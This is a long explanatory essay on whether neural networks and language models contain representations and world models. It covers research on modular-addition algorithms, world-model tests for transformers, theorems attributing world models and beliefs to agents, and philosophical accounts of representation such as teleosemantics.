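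The model might have memorised these pairs from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which gave each code a different name but kept the relations between the colours the same. The model scored 36 per cent on the rotated colours, and 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random. Memorised pairs would not have helped with the rotated colours, so the model must have used the relations between them.

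A lookup table can generalise a little if it accepts approximate matches. Yetman considers an English–French translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has never been given "kitty", but that word shares *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so it outputs *chaton*. He argues that this system still relies on representation, because it compares its input with stored representations of letter pairs. That may be so, but representing letter pairs does not amount to representing kittens. The translator would also output *chaton* for the "kit" in "tool kit".

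Yetman nevertheless holds that no behaviour proves that a system uses a representation. Suppose that Maha is driving home from work along a memorised route when her partner calls and asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven there from her current location, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on paper or in her head, but she may instead have tried every road in turn, or have a habit of turning right that happened to take her to the school. Even if she had not reached the school, she might have had a perfect map, because roadworks could have blocked the way. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, likewise conclude that the mapping from inputs to outputs is not enough evidence about the mechanism between them.

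Some behaviour is much better evidence of internal states than other behaviour. Suppose Maha quickly completed fifty errands from fifty different places. Trying every road would have taken her far longer than using a map, and always turning right would usually have failed. We could rule out both explanations without looking inside her head, though we still could not tell what kind of map she had.

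### Networks that give the same answers in different ways

Block's machine is imaginary, but researchers have found real networks that give the same answers but differ internally. One example is *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. The networks usually arranged the numbers in circles in their activation space.

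Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that adds numbers by adding their angles on such a circle. On a clock face, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°, which add up to 180°, the position of 6. Zhong's team called this the *clock* algorithm and found that some of their networks used it.

Other networks used a method the researchers called the *pizza* algorithm. These networks average the two points to get a point inside the circle. The average of the points at 60° and 120° lies in the direction of 90°, half the angle of the right answer, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the disc the point falls in. The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate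 by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers restricted one pizza network to a single circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of the problems correctly; with three circles, it answered 91.4 per cent.

The final answers of a well-trained clock network and a well-trained pizza network are the same. But a network also gives a score to every possible answer before choosing the highest. For the problem *a* + *b*, a pizza network that uses one circle gives answer *c* a score proportional to

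|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

where *k* is a whole number that fixes the order of the numbers around the circle. The clock algorithm uses only the second factor. Its score for the right answer should therefore be the same for every problem, whereas the pizza algorithm's score shrinks as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle of one network in turn, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Whether two networks behave in the same way can thus depend on how much of their output we count as behaviour.

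It is also debatable whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, only one whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, namely 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that all the sets share. On this view, clock and pizza differ only in the way that two programs do when they follow the same plan but store their data differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this by showing that the discs in pizza networks are flattened versions of a doughnut-shaped surface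 found in other networks, though its analysis covers only modular addition.

In a *linear* network, which computes only weighted sums, the internal states can take almost any form. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights:

output = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

A two-layer linear network computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*₁*x* is the activity of the hidden layer. If *W*₁ is replaced with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, the network still gives the same output for every input, but its hidden activity becomes *QW*₁*x*. To illustrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve the task of placing items in a hierarchy while the hidden activity for the items, plotted as points, forms the outline of an elephant.

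Researchers took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and altered its hidden activity for 1,024 images until, taken together, the activity resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

This is consistent with the argument from different futures. The hidden layer is the only route from input to output in these networks, so items that need different outputs must produce different hidden activity. But the argument barely limits which items have similar activity. Researchers often compare brains and networks by checking whether the same items have similar activity in both. Braun and colleagues show that two systems can match in this respect while computing different things, or differ while computing the same thing.

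Testing how well a network tolerates damage can narrow the possibilities for its internal states. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output can multiply by 6 using weights of 2 and 3, or weights of 20 and 0.3. If a fault adds 0.1 to the second weight, an input of 1 produces an error of 0.2 with the first pair of weights and 2 with the second pair. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks that best withstand random errors in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities among their hidden states, and that the training data determine this pattern. Neither tolerance of noise in the input nor good performance on new data guarantees that a network has this pattern.

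Their proofs concern which networks are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. When they trained the digit network from small initial weights, its hidden states reflected the task without special intervention, whereas producing the elephants took deliberate effort. Arbitrary arrangements may therefore be rare in practice.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare two networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network does. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of fifteen. The researchers trained the other in the standard way to reproduce the first network's picture.

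Every neuron has an activation at every pixel, so the researchers could also print each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's pictures were a patchwork with no symmetry until the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change produced a meaningless distortion. Two other pictures from the site showed the same contrast.

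Kumar and colleagues call the internal states of the trained network *fractured*, because it draws the two sides of the skull by separate means when one would do. They also call them *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect one another. In their view, the bred network knows that the skull is symmetric and the trained one does not. This claim concerns how each network produces the picture and what would happen if someone changed the network, so we cannot confirm or refute it from the picture alone.

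They suspect that large language models are fractured too, but have much less evidence for this. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for counting different things would explain this, but so would a single mechanism that the animal words sometimes disrupt.

### More demanding tests of behaviour

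Legal moves and correct answers are weak evidence of a system's internal states, partly because they are easy to produce. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

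Their own tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two histories lead to the same position, a model that has learned the game should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should allow a continuation that is legal from only one of them only after the history that leads there. These continuations may be many moves long. Checking only the next move may not reveal that two positions differ, just as the light on the multiples-of-three machine is red both after one 1 and after two.

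Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random routes. The last column of the table below shows how often each model still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal one.

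| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations from the same position | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from the last layer of all three models, including the two that rarely allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place. In those two models, something else about the route also affected what the model did next. By the argument from different futures, each model's total state distinguished between routes that ended at the same intersection.

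The low scores of the first two models are partly due to their training. The test counts every legal turn as a proper continuation, but these models were trained only on efficient routes, so it was reasonable for them to give a wasteful turn a low probability. The test is fairer for the model trained on random wandering, which still failed it for half of the positions. To reconstruct a map from this model's directions, the researchers needed streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional slips cannot explain the result. Yet the model's inconsistencies did little harm on this task, since it produced a valid route 97 per cent of the time even when the researchers replaced half of its turns.

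They found a similar gap in GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. It solved all of their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21 per cent of the time.

In their 2025 work on planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues tested a model's *inductive bias*, meaning the rules it tends to settle on when data are scarce. They invented many small datasets in which the right output depended only on the true state of the world, trained the model briefly on each, and checked what it predicted for new inputs. A model that has learned the true states should give the same output for two inputs in the same state, whichever dataset it has just seen, and often different outputs for inputs in different states.

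One test world is a line with five positions, along which each token means a step left, a step right or no move. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for treating different positions differently. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer may have done worse because it can recompute the position from the earlier moves, whereas a recurrent network has to carry it forward in its internal state. All the models tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, such as the middle three. They had learned to predict the next token, and these positions are interchangeable for that purpose.

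For the orbits, the true state was the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The transformer, which had 109 million weights, predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues retrained it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the true state, and compared it with a model that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states. This fits its failure to recover Newton's law of gravitation even after they trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems.

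Missing information about the planets' masses may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but if the planet is much lighter than its sun, its path hardly depends on that mass. A network can therefore predict the path without distinguishing heavier planets from lighter ones. In principle, a slight wobble of the sun would reveal the mass. But Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and the transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 times that distance. The missing masses cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas that the researchers extracted from the transformer's predictions did not involve the distance between planet and sun, which can be calculated from the positions in the input.

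## Theorems that attribute world models and beliefs to capable agents

The transformer trained on planetary orbits had one task, which it could do without distinguishing heavy planets from light ones. A system that has to achieve many different goals can ignore less about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at enough goals, we can infer how its environment works from its choices alone, to within a known error. This seems to contradict the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

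Other theorems start from Dennett's intentional stance and specify when an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to a system. Their conditions on the system are much weaker, and the attributed beliefs may be false or trivial.

### How choices give away probabilities

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to its next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These *transition probabilities* never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of every transition probability. Interpretability researchers often use the term for a representation of the current state, such as the position on a board, which is not enough on its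 own to predict what an action will do.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its *depth*, *n*. They can also be combined into alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

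Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. An observer who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal with two options. The robot must either beep and then have the door open on at most *k* of ten pushes, or flash a light and then have the door open on more than *k*. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so it can only choose whether to beep or flash.

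| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

As the observer raises *k*, a perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each goal, not the robot pushing the door.

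A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Goals with more pushes give better estimates because the proportion of pushes that open the door varies less.

Each push adds two sub-goals (going to the door and pushing it, then getting a particular result), and the beep or flash adds one. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. In general, if the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

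√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 101, which allows fifty attempts, the error is at most √(0.5/100) ≈ 0.07 if the agent is perfect and √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if δ = 0.5. If δ = 0.9, the agent may fail to reach most of its goals, but the error is still at most about 0.22, and raising *n* to 1,001 lowers this limit to about 0.07.

The bound is less informative about rare events. When *P* = 0.01 and *n* = 101, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.014, which is larger than *P*. Such an agent might treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

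### Which agents the theorem covers

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error depended on both the agents' experience and the depth of the goals:

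| Training steps | Error, depth 10 | Error, depth 100 | Error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

The agents in this experiment estimated the transition probabilities from their experience and planned with those estimates, so the experiment does not test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, not to the estimates. The error hardly falls beyond depth 100, probably because the procedure has by then recovered nearly all of the agent's model and the remaining error comes from the agent's estimates.

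The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the next step. If a robot's only goal is to open a door immediately, by either pushing or pulling, it needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely. If both work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent with only immediate goals place no limits on the transition probabilities.

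*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that decides between beeping and flashing by tossing a fair coin can achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal, yet an observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be less than 0.5.

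The second assumption is that the agent can see the state of the environment. The theorem holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. After the first action, a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door fifty times, so it can do as well as any other robot without knowing where it is or whether it has achieved its goal. But it still has to choose the better first action, which requires the right probability.

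Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the transitions. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written out in full, the original either-or goal with fifty attempts lists all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sequences of results. He uses goals with just two alternatives, such as one opening or *s* failures in a row. A perfect robot would aim for three failures in a row (34 per cent) over one opening (30 per cent), but for one opening over four failures in a row (24 per cent). From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the door opens on between 27.5 and 31.8 per cent of pushes.

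Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a companion theorem in 2024 about agents that keep succeeding when somebody changes their environment. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that, if wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, would make a cold room colder. An agent that coped with such changes would have to distinguish causes from correlations. According to Richens and colleagues, this takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events affects the other.

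### From "determines" to "contains"

The theorem establishes that the agent's policy, the full rule that gives its action for every history and goal, determines a world model. Richens and colleagues go on to conclude that the agent *contains* a world model, and that its activations must encode one, since the policy is a function of those activations.

The second conclusion needs care, because a network's activations differ for each goal. When the robot receives the goal with *k* = 3, its activations have to determine whether it beeps or flashes, but they need not encode the figure of 30 per cent. The observer obtains that figure outside the robot, by comparing the robot's responses to several goals.

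A robot that looked up its first action in a table would satisfy the theorem equally well. The entries would together determine the probability, but no single entry would record it, and no part of the robot would ever consult them all together. A separate argument, about compactness, suggests that a real network is very unlikely to work like this if it can handle a vast range of goals, for the same reason that a language model cannot be a complete look-up table.

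Information about the door must still be somewhere in the robot. The observer's procedure starts with none, and the robot's responses could not depend reliably on the door's stickiness by accident. So the theorem supports the claim that the system as a whole, including its weights, carries the information. It does not identify a vehicle, and there may be no single state that represents the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

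The theorem is also hard to apply to a real system. To verify that δ is small, an observer has to know how well the best possible agent would do, and for these goals that depends on the same probabilities the observer is trying to find. Someone studying an agent in an unfamiliar environment therefore usually has to assume, without fully verifying it, that the agent is competent.

### Interpretation maps

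Dennett's stance attributes beliefs to a system as a whole. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, apply a similar idea to the system's internal states. An *interpretation map* assigns each state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for something the system cannot observe directly. The map comes with a model of how that hidden thing produces the system's inputs. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's belief is the result of updating the old state's belief on that input by Bayes' rule.

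Consider a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and has three states. It starts in state A, moves to B whenever the coin lands heads, and moves to C whenever it lands tails. An observer might interpret it as trying to work out whether the coin has two heads or two tails:

| State | Belief the observer assigns | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two heads 50%, two tails 50% | B | C |
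| B | Certainly two heads | B | C |
| C | Certainly two tails | B | C |

If the machine is in A and the coin lands heads, the two-tailed coin is ruled out. The new belief should be certainty that the coin has two heads, which is what the map assigns to B. Further heads don't change this belief, and the machine stays in B. If the coin then lands tails, the machine has observed something it "believed" to be impossible. Bayes' rule does not specify what to believe after an event of probability zero, so the move to C is allowed and the map is consistent.

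Now suppose that the observer's model has two biased coins instead, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. After one head, the probability that the first coin is being tossed should rise from 50 to 80 per cent, so the observer assigns 80 per cent to B. After a second head it should be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent, but the machine is still in B, so this map fails. A machine that stored the difference between the numbers of heads and tails would pass, because the probability depends only on that difference.

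The condition therefore excludes some maps but allows many others. Another consistent map for the three-state machine interprets B as "the last toss was heads" and C as "the last toss was tails". If the machine is fed tosses of an ordinary coin, these beliefs are true, while the beliefs about two-headed and two-tailed coins are false whenever it is in B or C. Both maps are consistent because the condition concerns only the machine's internal changes, not whether the beliefs are true of the outside world. A trivial map also satisfies the condition by assigning all three states the same belief about tomorrow's weather and treating every toss as irrelevant to it.

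Some machines have only trivial maps, which assign the same belief to every state. Virgo and colleagues prove this for machines with finitely many states and so much noise that any input might take them from any state to any other. A state in such a machine could follow any input, so it cannot record which input arrived.

### Goals and beliefs for any behaviour

A theorist who can observe only a system's behaviour has even more freedom in what to attribute to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes attributing a mental state as choosing an imaginary environment and a condition for success. The attribution is permissible if the system behaves exactly as it should to maximise its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, regardless of what its real environment is like.

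By this standard, every system has some permissible interpretation. For example, we can suppose that nothing the system does affects its chance of success, which makes any behaviour optimal. Every deterministic system also has an interpretation that meets a stricter requirement, that its behaviour be the *only* optimal behaviour for the goal, because we can suppose that any other behaviour would have no chance of success. Dennett gives an example of this kind, a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. Systems that behave randomly can never meet the stricter requirement, because some deterministic behaviour would always do just as well.

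McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem". Checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal cannot identify agents, because every system passes. Most systems have many permissible interpretations, which can differ greatly. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not yet provide a way to judge which are better. Dennett's answer was that the stance should predict a lot about a system from little information, but they have not formalised this criterion.

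Their work also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. On its first step it either succeeds and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y, and it cannot tell which. In X it could succeed again by pressing button A, and in Y it could succeed for the first time by pressing B. It should press B even if it ends up in X nine times out of ten, because in X it has nothing left to gain. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it was certain of being in Y.

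McGregor and colleagues prove that the attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule if each update also assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded. Ordinary updating works too if the observer redefines the goal so that only the first success counts. In either case, the beliefs that explain the behaviour depend on how the observer describes the goal.

The framework also cannot distinguish thoughts that are true in exactly the same situations. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The same behaviour is optimal for both beliefs, although the two thoughts might take different amounts of time or lead to different mistakes.

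### What regulators have to model

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator keeps something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The paper's claim became influential in control theory and cognitive science, although artificial life researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

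Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than their paper's title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues have a more basic objection. They read Conant and Ashby as showing only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a fixed rule for choosing its actions, and then calling this rule a model. But the rule might prescribe the same action in every situation.

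Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which applies to every regulator, but the model is one that an outside observer attributes to the regulator. A thermostat with two states, heating and off, illustrates the theorem. The room warms by one degree a minute while the thermostat is heating and cools at the same rate while it is off. The thermostat switches to heating if the room is at 19° or below, switches off if it is at 21° or above, and otherwise stays as it is. Starting at 19° with the heating on, the room goes to 20°, 21°, 20° and back to 19°, and the cycle repeats.

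Suppose an observer regards 19° to 21° as the acceptable range. In this cycle, the thermostat is heating only when the room is at 19° or 20°, and off only when the room is at 20° or 21°. The observer can therefore interpret the heating state as the belief "the room is at 19° or 20°", and the off state as the belief "the room is at 20° or 21°".

These beliefs change as they should. If the room is at 19° or 20° and the heating is on, then a minute later it will be at 20° or 21°. If the sensor then reports at least 21°, the room must be at 21°. The thermostat switches off, and the belief associated with being off includes 21°. That belief is less precise than the evidence warrants, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information, provided that the new belief never excludes a possibility that the old belief and the evidence leave open.

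The general theorem rests on the same construction. If a system can stay within the acceptable range indefinitely from some starting point, there is a set of pairs of system and environment states that it never leaves once inside. The belief attributed to each system state consists of the environment states paired with it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently and that, according to them, the system's goal is always satisfied. Conversely, any system with such beliefs about its environment is a good regulator of it.

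The observer must first decide where the system ends and its environment starts, what counts as acceptable, and which set of combinations to use. If the observer of the thermostat accepts anything from 18° to 22°, a larger set becomes available, in which heating means "between 18° and 21°" and off means "between 19° and 22°". The original set remains available too, so the beliefs attributed to the same thermostat depend on the observer's choices.

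The theorem also covers a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one state, the theorem attributes to it a single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. A detective's state, by contrast, changes with each clue, so the attributed beliefs would follow the progress of the case. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, and they think this explains why the robots appear to be model-free. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that an engineer who wants a good regulator must begin by building a model.

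### Using the theorems to study internal states

Richens and colleagues obtain a definite answer because they assume that the agent succeeds in its real environment. They also consider an agent that chooses well according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model. If a robot's model had the door opening on 60 per cent of pushes, the robot would switch from flashing to beeping at *k* = 6, and the observer would infer 0.6. The observer would have to test the door to find out whether it really opens that often or the robot is mistaken.

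In both cases the observer set the robot's goal and so knows what it is. Levine notes that without this knowledge, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a world model. McGregor and colleagues describe the same freedom of interpretation.

The work of Richens and colleagues gives researchers a reason to keep looking when a probe of one layer finds no information about how a network's environment changes. If the network achieves many long sequences of goals, it must contain that information. The probe may be too simple, or the information may be in the weights and never appear as a whole in any one set of activations. A network may also have a good world model but plan badly with it, in which case a probe could find information that isn't evident from the network's choices.

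Interpretation maps are more useful once a researcher has a candidate vehicle. If a direction in activation space represents a belief about some hidden quantity, its activity should change with each new input roughly as that belief ought to. A candidate that fails this test probably represents something else, or represents the quantity only in combination with other states. (The mathematical condition applies to a machine's total state, and a single direction is only part of that.)

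Many incompatible interpretations can pass the same test, as the three-state machine shows. Virgo and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that we might choose between them using facts beyond a system's internal changes, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it to do.

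## Functional accounts: representation as information put to use

Attributing beliefs explains very little if even a doorstop can have a belief about a door. The philosopher William Ramsey makes a similar complaint about cognitive science in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), arguing that scientists should call an internal state a representation only if doing so explains something that calling it a cause would not.

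Ramsey compares representations to the celestial spheres of early astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars circled the Earth every day, and a solid sphere explained why they kept their positions relative to one another. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, which left the sphere with nothing to explain, but he and others went on believing in it. Ramsey argues that the idea of representation helped explain thinking in theories that treat it as the manipulation of symbols, and that researchers then carried the idea over into theories of neural networks, where it mostly explains nothing.

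Ramsey asks us to imagine a purely mechanical theory of some mental ability. The theory would need internal states that respond to particular inputs and help produce the output. But many researchers would say that any such state represents its input, which makes a theory without representations almost inconceivable. He takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong, because the claim that minds use representations was supposed to be refutable by evidence.

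Functional accounts try to meet Ramsey's demand by holding that a state represents something because of the information it carries and how the system uses that information. Yetman gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is and what lies in between, one explanation covers all the routes, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different for each.

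### Why correlation is too cheap

The usual measure of information is *mutual information*. It depends on entropy, H, which measures in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that comes up heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X, on average:

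I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a neural network processes images from a camera at a stable gate, and we hope that one of its neurons detects horses. We show the network 1,000 pictures: 500 of horses (200 of them wearing saddles), 400 of cows by day and 100 of cows at night. The neuron fires for every horse and every cow at night, but never for a cow by day.

| Property of the picture | Uncertainty beforehand (bits) | Uncertainty once we know whether the neuron fired | Mutual information |
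|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a horse | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Shows a saddle | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Shows a horse, or a cow at night | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The neuron carries information about saddles, although it would fire just as often if every horse were bareback. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the saddles carry 0.17 bits about the neuron, but nobody thinks a saddle represents a neuron. Even a negligible correlation provides some information, so a neuron that fired at 51 per cent of horses and 49 per cent of an equal number of cows would carry about 0.0003 bits about which animal was in view.

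Demanding a stronger correlation, or saying that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, would not let us count any of the neuron's responses as mistakes. Of the three properties in the table, the neuron carries the most information about "horse, or cow at night", and every response is correct if that is what it represents.

### Can the neuron be wrong?

Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, a disjunction being an "or" statement. Most people would say the neuron mistakes the cow for a horse. A theory based on correlation alone can't count this as an error, because every apparent mistake adds another item to the list of things the neuron represents. According to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, this was the main obstacle for philosophers such as Fred Dretske who tried to explain representation in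 terms of information.

The dialogue argues that interpretability research faces the same obstacle. Researchers often look for a direction in activation space that is active when and only when horses are present. If the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, its horse direction will fail this test. Researchers may then mistake it for one of the many vehicles that respond to several unrelated things, when it in fact represents only horses and is sometimes active in error.

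If we say a horse detector is wrong because we know what it is for, the standard of correctness comes from us, as it does when we say that an encyclopaedia contains an error. Philosophers wanted to explain how a mind could be wrong by its own standards, without anyone to interpret it.

A commenter on the dialogue proposes taking the standard from the system's predictions. Suppose the horse neuron fires and the network then confidently predicts that a torch would reveal a horse. If the light reveals a cow, the network was wrong. If the network had given even odds to a brown coat and a black-and-white one, "horse, or cow at night" might be a fair description of what the neuron means. This proposal suits a language model, because we can compare its predictions with the actual next token. It helps less with a neuron that only opens a gate, and it assumes that the prediction is about what the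 torch will reveal.

### What a state is for

Ruth Garrett Millikan proposed in the 1980s that the standard comes from history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped our ancestors survive, which is why we have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A stopped heart still has this function, which is why we can say it has failed. Similarly, if a state exists because it responded to horses, its function is to indicate horses, and it malfunctions when it responds to a cow. Theories of this kind are called *teleosemantic*, from the Greek word for purpose.

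A state's history can leave its content unclear. Toads have a state that is triggered by small, dark, moving objects, which are often flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the philosopher Karen Neander's view that this state represents small, dark, moving objects, because toads that responded to them caught more flies. Others would say that it represents flies, or food. The toad's history doesn't clearly favor one of these views, because the three descriptions nearly always applied to the same things in its ancestors' environment. But if someone rolls a small, dark, inedible pellet past the toad, the state is correct on Neander's view and mistaken on the other two.

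*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) begins with the behaviour that needs explaining. A *task function* is an outcome that a system achieves robustly, across a range of circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. Shea discusses three such processes: natural selection, contributing to the organism's own survival, and learning from feedback. A state represents something if it has a relation to the world that the system can exploit and that helps explain how the system performs its task function.

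The relation may be a correlation, like the one between the neuron and horses. It may also be a *structural correspondence*, in which the relations among several states match the relations among the things they stand for. On a map, for example, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between towns. In a rat's hippocampus, different cells respond to different places, and the connections among the cells reflect which places are near each other. The rat can use these connections to plan a route.

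On Shea's account, a correspondence counts as a representation only if the system can exploit it. Braun, Grant and Saxe found weights for which a network's hidden activity formed the outline of an elephant, but nothing later in the network responds to the outline, so by this standard the network does not represent an elephant. By contrast, the networks that do clock arithmetic use the positions of numbers on a circle to work out their answers.

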